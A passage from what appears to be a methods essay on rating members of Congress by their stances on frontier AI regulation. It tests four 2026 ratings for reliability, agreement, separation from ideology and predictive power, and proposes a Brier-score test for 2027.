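Questionnaires allow another check. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, to account for respondents interpreting the same survey question differently. In a health example from *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, respondents rate their own difficulty in moving around, then use the same scale to rate Paul, who runs 20 km twice a week, and Mary, who jogs 4 km twice a week. The researcher uses the ratings of Paul and Mary to adjust the respondents' self-ratings.

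Suppose two candidates rate how strictly they would regulate frontier developers, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strictly), and then rate two imaginary senators.

| Position rated | Republican candidate | Democratic candidate |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate's own | 4 | 3 |
| A senator who would only make companies publish safety plans | 4 | 1 |
| A senator who would require government testing before release | 5 | 3 |

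The Democrat is the stricter of the two, although the Republican looks stricter on the raw scores. The Democrat's own position matches that of the senator who wants testing, while the Republican's matches that of the senator who wants published plans.

This works only if the candidates understand the descriptions in the same way and rate themselves by the same standard they use for others. Many campaigns would also refuse to rate imaginary senators, and researchers can't apply the method to past votes or speeches. They can still use it to check coders, by mixing the same invented statements into every batch and seeing whether each coder or language model places them at the same points on the scale.

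### Testing whether two groups share a scale

When several items link two groups, a researcher can test whether each item works the same way in both. In an early draft titled *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013) ran this test on studies that put legislators and ordinary voters on one scale. In these studies, survey respondents say how they would vote on bills that senators have already voted on. The shared scale requires each of these bills to have the same difficulty and discrimination for voters as for senators.

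Lewis and Tausanovitch used data from two well-known studies to compare a model with shared values for legislators and survey respondents with one that estimated the values separately for each group. The separate model was much better in both studies. In a study with 27 shared questions, the overall share of correct predictions rose only from 83.1% to 83.3%, but accuracy on legislators' votes on the shared bills rose from 81% to 88%. Accuracy for survey respondents barely changed. Respondents far outnumbered legislators and had largely determined the shared values, which therefore fitted the legislators poorly.

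The same test could compare Republicans with Democrats. If most of the signatures on AI bills come from Democrats, the shared values will mainly describe how Democrats behave, and the overall fit may still look good. The results should therefore include how well the model predicts each party's acts on each shared item.

The test needs at least two shared items, because a researcher can always shift and stretch one group's scale to make a single item fit both groups perfectly. Even with five or six AI items, finding no difference would be weak evidence that the parties share a scale, because few Republicans may have performed any of the acts. The test also can't detect a bias that affects every item equally, since that looks the same as a difference in stance.

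### Reporting the result

A model can estimate the position of every member of Congress, including those with no relevant record, by starting from the average for the member's party. Suppose earlier evidence puts Republicans at 50% low support, 35% middle and 15% high, and Democrats at 20%, 35% and 45%. If a member of each party votes yes on the contested bill, the estimated probability of high support is 30% for the Republican and 63% for the Democrat. This difference comes entirely from their parties, since both voted the same way. If both also cosponsor the frontier bill, the probabilities rise to 71% and 89%.

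Party averages can be misleading when both parties are divided. The Miami Herald described Democratic proposals in June 2026 as split between compromise and sweeping regulation. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) found Republicans divided over children's safety and copyright. A published rating should therefore show two estimates, one that starts from the party average and one that treats each level as equally likely at the start.

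On a continuous scale, the researcher can report how much of the estimate comes from the party:

party share = party precision ÷ (party precision + precision from the member's own acts)

If members typically differ from their party's average by 0.7, the party precision is 1 ÷ 0.7², or about 2.04. If a member's own acts add a precision of 0.68, the party share is 75%, and readers should know that the rating mostly describes the member's colleagues.

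Each estimate also needs a margin of error. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) presents a method for estimating ideal points and their standard errors together. But a standard error is calculated as if the model's assumptions were true, so it doesn't account for the possibility that an anchor is wrong or that Republicans were never asked to sign. The researcher also has to show how the estimate changes under different assumptions.

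A simple rule is to publish the shortest run of neighbouring levels whose probabilities add up to at least 80%. The senator who voted yes and cosponsored would be rated "high", at 86%. The one who voted yes but didn't cosponsor would be rated "middle to high", at 85%. For a senator with no record, the probabilities would reach 80% only with all three levels included, so the published answer would be "not enough evidence".

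The rating should also be "not enough evidence" when the range depends on an assumption that nobody can check. For example, the Republican with ten unsigned bills would be "middle to high" using Republicans' signing rates and "low to middle" using Democrats' rates. A researcher who doesn't know which rates apply should give that rating, followed by the senator's yes vote and the list of unsigned bills.

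## Testing a measure: the 2026 ratings of Congress

Most members of Congress have done too little about frontier AI to be rated with confidence. Several people have still tried, and by late November 2026 there were at least six ratings of members' views on AI. The four best documented seem to give conflicting results on whether Republicans and Democrats differ.

The earliest rating appeared in January. Its creator had Anthropic's language model Claude search the web for each member's statements, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o score them on three things: how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at almost any mental task), how much the member worried about a threat to humanity's existence, and how far the race with China drove the member's views. NOTUS published its rating in June, sorting members into three groups: generally critical of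 AI, generally positive and mixed.

Newsweek launched its AI Policy Scorecard in September. Its scale runs from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster") (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). The ratings draw on voting records, sponsorships and public statements, according to a summary of Newsweek's launch coverage in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In November, Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026) announced the AI Risk Record, a website that grades members on how seriously they take existential risk from AI.

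| Rating | Question | Who coded | Coverage | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January rating | Does the member take AGI, and the danger to humanity, seriously? | Claude and GPT-4o, with spot checks by the creator | All members, but no substantial quotations for 151 | About 20 take AGI seriously, with no clear party split |
| NOTUS, June | Is the member critical of AI, positive or mixed? | One journalist, who then asked the offices | 256 members | Nearly 70% of Republicans positive, nearly 60% of Democrats critical |
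| Newsweek, September | Is the member a sceptic or a booster on five subjects? | Newsweek | All 537 members | Data centres: Republicans 3.64, Democrats 1.97. National security: 4.4 and 3.9 |
| Amram's AI Risk Record, November | Has the member taken catastrophic risk seriously in public? | Claude, then Amram, who checked nearly all the senators | Members of the next Congress | 42 senators and 120 House members graded A or B |

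### Why they disagree about the parties

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. The January rating shows this best, because the same models assessed the same members on the same evidence. Its creator named 21 members who took AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders. The parties look identical on that question but differ widely on concern about safety. The creator judged nine of the ten Democrats, and Sanders, to be at least somewhat concerned, compared with at most four of the ten Republicans. The other Republicans mostly worried about losing a race with China.

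Newsweek's averages vary in the same way. The parties are 1.67 points apart on data centres and only 0.5 apart on national security, and Newsweek describes them as close on every subject except data centres. Even the gap on data centres depends on how the question is worded. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) calls restrictions on giant data centres a rare issue with huge support in both parties, citing September's lopsided House vote for a bill on their electricity costs. A Republican can want more data centres and also want them to pay for their own power. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, sponsored the Senate version of that bill, and Newsweek still scored him at 3.2, which it counted as a booster's score.

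NOTUS asked the broadest question, so its result is the hardest to interpret. As an example of evidence for a "positive" rating, it cites an article by Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, favouring easier permits for AI infrastructure. Its example for a "critical" rating is a warning about privacy from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Neither is about frontier AI risk. The "critical" group also included members who disagreed about policy. That same month, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between those who favoured cooperation and compromise and those who favoured sweeping regulation.

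The percentages also leave out everyone NOTUS couldn't sort. Nearly 70% of 118 Republicans is about 82 people, out of roughly 270 Republicans in Congress. The rest may be just as positive, but they may also have said little because they had no view. (NOTUS's total of 256 is slightly off too, since its counts for the parties and independents add up to 255.)

Dates may explain some of the disagreement. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that much of the earlier bipartisanship on AI had stopped during his three years in Congress. In September, after employees of AI companies warned publicly about extinction, Solender found several new bipartisan efforts within a week, including a caucus on small AI businesses that also planned to work on a federal framework. LaCasse also found proposals from both parties after the summer's cyber incidents. A rating made in June could therefore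 have shown the parties further apart than one made in October.

The ratings can't show how much concern changed between January and November, because the two counts answer different questions. The January count of about 20 members covers those who took AGI seriously, some of whom weren't worried about safety at all. The November count of 162 covers anyone whose statements earned an A or a B, including newly elected members. To separate the effect of time from the effect of the question, someone could run the January prompts on statements made up to January and again on statements made up to November, using the same models both times. Running Amram's rubric on both sets as well would show how much the choice of question matters.

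Coding errors can shrink or widen the measured gap between parties. Suppose that 70% of one party and 30% of the other hold a view, and that coders get one member in five wrong at random. They will record 62% and 38%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 24. Suppose instead that the coders make no random errors, but half of the members in each party have left too little evidence to code, and the coders assign them their party's majority view. They will record 85% and 15%, a gap of 70 points.

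The January creator called the scores noisy, so random error could partly explain why they show no party split. The sample of twenty names is also small. If members who take AGI seriously were drawn at random from a larger pool, a ten-ten split would be compatible with Democrats making up anywhere from about 27% to 73% of that pool. The NOTUS ratings could instead exaggerate the party split, because their author knew each member's party while sorting.

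### Repeating the coding

Reliability is the easiest thing to test and should be tested first, since a rating that changes when someone repeats it can pass the later tests only by luck. The January rating, NOTUS's rating and Amram's rating were all published without a measure of agreement between independent coders, such as Cohen's kappa. Newsweek's articles about its scorecard don't include one either.

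The creator of the January ratings compared many quotations with their sources and found few errors. Amram reviewed the grade of nearly every senator and made "a few tweaks", but couldn't check the House as thoroughly. These checks help, but a person who sees Claude's grade before reading the evidence may be inclined to accept it. In the Senate, 42% of members received an A or B, compared with about 28% in the House. Senators may just talk more about AI, since they have larger staffs and more press attention. A second coder who graded 50 members of each chamber without seeing the first grades could show whether the weaker checking in the House contributed to this gap.

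The repeat should include the search as well as the grading, because Claude found nothing substantial for 151 members and may have missed statements by some of them. Two independent searches give a rough estimate of how many members with relevant statements were missed by both. Suppose that, out of 100 members, the first search finds relevant statements by 60, the second finds them by 50, and 40 members appear in both. The second search caught two-thirds of the members that the first one found. If it catches two-thirds of all members with relevant statements, there are 50 ÷ ⅔, or 75, such members. Together the searches found 70, so they missed about five. The estimate will be too low if both searches overlook the same obscure newsletters, which is likely if both use Claude.

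The January rating would be the easiest to repeat. Its creator published the code, and a full run costs about $300.

### Agreement between ratings

Two ratings that measure the same thing should put the same members in roughly the same places. The ratings appear to agree on the few members whose scores are available in more than one. The January rating lists Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders as serious about both AGI and safety. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) gives Hawley an overall score of 2, Blumenthal just under 2 and Sanders 1.3, all near the sceptical end.

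However, these are three of the most outspoken members of Congress on AI, and a rating that got them wrong would be useless. The article also lists members because they might support a pause on data centre construction. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, scores 1.7 and so looks more sceptical than Hawley. The article's evidence is his call for a statewide moratorium on new data centres, and he isn't on the January list. The article describes similar objections to data centres from Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican who scores 2.3 and isn't on the January list either. Neither case shows that one of the ratings is wrong. Newsweek's rating covers five subjects, and its "Safety & Privacy" category doesn't separate catastrophic risk from the rest.

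The January scores for existential risk and Amram's grades are the only two ratings that measure nearly the same thing. The January data and the AI Risk Record are both public, so anyone could compare them member by member. Most members who scored high in January should have an A or a B in November. For any who don't, reading their statements could show whether the member's position changed or one of the coders made a mistake.

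Even close agreement between those two ratings would be limited evidence that they are accurate. Both used Claude and drew on many of the same statements, and Amram built on the January work. If Claude tends to treat a colourful remark about robots as concern about extinction, both ratings will contain that mistake. Amram also describes DConAI, a similar project that covers more topics but that Amram thinks has had less human review, and has proposed merging the two projects. A merger would save work but leave one fewer independent rating for comparison. Comparing a rating based only on statements with one based only on signatures and votes would be more useful, because those two are less likely to share errors.

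### Separation from general ideology

A rating of positions on AI should contain information that a left-right score doesn't. Of the four creators, only the January creator published a direct comparison, plotting the scores against ideology scores from the bill-tracking site GovTrack. How seriously members took AGI showed no obvious relation to their ideology. The members most worried about existential risk were mostly Democrats, and the most conservative members were the most likely to discuss AI purely as a contest with China.

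The AGI result is only a weak pass, because random numbers would also be unrelated to ideology. The repeat coding therefore has to come first.

Party alone reproduces much of the NOTUS rating. Labelling every Republican "positive" and every Democrat "critical" would match NOTUS on a little under two-thirds of the members it sorted. For the rest, the rating could be adding information beyond party, or it may be wrong. Newsweek's party averages can't show whether its scorecard adds information beyond party and ideology, because members could line up by ideology within each party even if the averages were equal.

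The comparison with ideology should therefore take place within each party. The correlation need not be zero, since members' positions on AI may well be related to their other views. A better standard is how closely two separate codings of the same members agree. If two codings of House Republicans correlate at 0.8, and the rating correlates with their left-right scores at 0.3, the coders are mostly picking up something other than ideology. If the second correlation is 0.75, the rating adds little to a left-right score.

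### Known groups

Some members' positions are clear enough to serve as a check. Solender named three pairs who were promoting frontier AI bills in September: Hawley and Blumenthal, Lieu and Moran, and Trahan and Obernolte. A measure of support for binding duties should place all six well above Speaker Mike Johnson, who prefers self-regulation. The January list includes the first four but not Trahan or Obernolte. Their absence suggests that the January rating would be a poor measure of support for duties, though it isn't quite a failure of the rating, since members can back duties on developers without talking about AGI.

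Newsweek and NOTUS both counted sponsorship as evidence, so their ratings would pass this test almost automatically. To fix that, a coder would have to exclude each sponsor's bill and everything the sponsor said about it, then check whether the rest of the record still separates the sponsors from the opponents.

A lesser-known rating does worse at separating known groups. OpenPolicy AI's *All Politicians* scores all 100 senators on how well they align with five AI principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. It gives 100% to both Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Adam Schiff, who later introduced a bill to license advanced models, gets 85%. These scores would be badly wrong as a measure of support for binding duties, because Thune hadn't signed on to Hawley's testing bill by the middle of the year.

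Thune's perfect score may still be correct under the principles OpenPolicy AI lists, which are growth and well-being, fairness and human values, transparency, safety, and accountability. Hardly any politician opposes these, so most senators who mention them will look well aligned. The site gives each score a confidence level, and Thune's is only 60%, but a reader scanning the ranking will see the perfect score first.

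### Predicting what members do next

Newsweek came closest to testing its scores against later events when it compared them with the midterm results. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, 13 (87%) were boosters. Newsweek concluded that the members most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose. But the article doesn't give the share of boosters among all House Republicans, or among those in competitive seats. If boosters made up 80% of the comparison group, 15 members picked at random would include 13 or more boosters about 40% of the time. If they made up 70%, this would happen about 13% of the time. The article's Senate figure also contains an error, since it equates two of five defeated senators with 60%.

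The comparison would show that the scores predict who loses elections, which voters decide. A measure of stance should predict what members themselves do.

The January list is old enough for a rough test of that kind. Eight members led the frontier bills (Trahan and Obernolte; Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; Schiff; Lieu and Moran). Three of them, Beyer, Lieu and Moran, were on the January list of 21. A random selection of 21 members of Congress would have included about 0.3 of the eight on average, so the list did roughly ten times better than chance.

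A simpler predictor, the membership list of the House's 2024 AI task force, would also have identified at least three of the eight, and it was compiled without a language model. Obernolte and Lieu led the task force, and Beyer told NOTUS that he had served on it. If Lieu and Moran were already working on their bills in January, the January list made only one real prediction.

### Asking the offices

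NOTUS emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their label, which other raters should also do, though not in the same way. Ten members gave interviews and 38 sent statements, so about one in eleven replied. Communications staff for some of the Democrats also called, emailed and texted to say that "critical" was an oversimplification, and NOTUS moved about a dozen Democrats out of that group as a result. Only one Democrat in the "positive" group objected. One Republican office asked for a change, from "mixed" to very positive.

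The moves affected the headline result. Without them, the "critical" group would have had twelve more Democrats, raising its share of the Democrats whom NOTUS sorted from nearly 60% to about 68%. The parties would have looked about equally united, with almost 70% of each on its own side. After the moves, Republicans look more united than Democrats.

NOTUS describes only one case in detail, that of Dave Min, a California Democrat. At a roundtable earlier in the year, Min said that without preparation for AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After the email arrived, his office sent a statement in which it called AI's innovations exciting and mentioned safety and the effects on workers. NOTUS moved him to "mixed".

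Whether the change corrected the rating depends on what Min had said before the email. If he had often praised AI and NOTUS happened to find one alarming sentence, the first label was a mistake and the office was right to complain. If he had only ever sounded alarmed, the office produced the balanced statement because a reporter was about to print the word "critical", and NOTUS let the office change his rating. The second case looks more likely from the published account, because NOTUS gives only the reply as its reason for the move. The two statements are also compatible, since someone can find a technology exciting and fear what it will do.

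NOTUS should have added the reply to Min's record alongside the earlier statement instead of replacing that statement. There is still a reasonable defence of what it did, since a member's published statement counts towards the stance, whoever drafted it. NOTUS also told readers about the changes and reported the objections as a finding that some Democrats dislike being seen as fully against AI, which seems a fair reading of the calls.

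Letting offices change their own labels also affects the parties unequally. NOTUS's sources say Democrats might avoid an anti-AI label because of campaign money from the AI industry and concern about China. Republicans had less reason to object to "positive", which was also President Trump's position. Members who didn't reply kept whatever label they had, so the result depends partly on which offices had alert press staff.

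A better procedure would keep two codes for each member, one based only on evidence from before the email and one that includes the reply. Offices could correct factual errors, such as a misattributed quotation, a missing bill or an overlooked earlier speech. A coder who doesn't know the member's party or what the office asked for would then decide whether to change the code. Asking about a policy instead of a label would also help. "Would you vote to require independent testing before companies release the most capable models?" is harder to evade by saying the issue is nuanced, and if an office does so anyway, the rating can record that it declined to answer.

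### A test for 2027

None of the four ratings came with checkable predictions of members' later votes or signatures. The new Congress makes such a test fairly easy to set up, because every bill's cosponsor list will start empty when Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

Someone should save a copy of every rating before that date. The ratings may change, since Newsweek describes Hawley's score as his current one and Amram plans weekly updates. Without a saved copy, nobody could later show that a grade came before the vote it seemed to predict. To avoid another round of calls from press offices, the tester could keep the predictions secret and publish only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anybody changed the contents.

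The tester should also choose the outcomes in advance. Two are practical:

- cosponsorship, by the end of June, of any bill whose main effect is to put binding duties on frontier developers
- recorded votes on such duties, in committee or on the floor, leaving out any with less than a tenth of votes on the losing side

Congress may never vote on the bills, so the test has to work with cosponsorships alone. To give every member the same chance to cosponsor, the tester could send the text of the bills to all the offices in the same week and ask whether the member intends to sign on. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker supplies another outcome. It records, in members' own words, which technology investigations they plan to pursue once Democrats have subpoena power, so someone could check later who followed through. But many of the promises have little to do with duties on frontier developers. For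 example, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries promised in November to investigate Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Republicans will also have no subpoena power, so this outcome can't be used to compare the parties.

Counting correct predictions would be a poor way to score the test. Legisletter listed two cosponsors for Hawley's testing bill in mid-2026, so a forecaster who predicted that no senator would ever sign would have been right about 97 of the other 99. Forecasters instead use the Brier score, which works with probabilities:

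Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the member signs and 0 if not, and lower scores are better. If the member signs, a forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the total and a forecast of 10% adds 0.81.

In an invented example, 15 of 50 Democratic senators and 5 of 50 Republican senators sign. The baseline gives each Democrat a 30% chance of signing and each Republican a 10% chance. A rating picks out 20 Democrats, 12 of whom sign, and 10 Republicans, 4 of whom sign.

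| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Nobody signs | 0.200 |
| Party only | 0.150 |
| Party and rating, with accurate probabilities | 0.109 |
| Same rating, but 95% for the members it picks and 1% for the rest | 0.166 |

The last two forecasts pick out the same people, but the overconfident one scores worse than a forecast based only on party. This matters for ratings that give silent members a definite score. Raters would have to turn grades into probabilities before the test begins, and a rater who gives every senator with an A a 95% chance of signing will score worse for each one who doesn't.

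The baseline should include party, general ideology, seats on the committees that handle AI, and membership of the 2024 task force, since task force membership did well against the January list. The tester would fit this baseline to signatures on the 2025–26 bills, then check whether adding a rating improves the forecasts for 2027. Each rating should include a forecast for every returning member, using the baseline where the rating has no evidence. Otherwise, its creator could make the rating look accurate by covering only the easy cases.

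The test wouldn't be very powerful in the Senate. In the example, the rating improves on party by 0.041, with a margin of error of about 0.035, so even a good rating's improvement would barely exceed the margin. In the House, which has 435 members, the margin would be about half as large. The tester should also report results for each party separately, because a rating could do well overall by sorting Democrats correctly while being useless for Republicans.

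A rating that predicts votes no better than the baseline could still be a decent measure of stance, because members under party pressure may vote against what they have said in public. This pressure affects signatures less if they are collected before party leaders take a position. If the rating can't beat the baseline at predicting those signatures either, users would learn as much from the member's party, ideology and committees.
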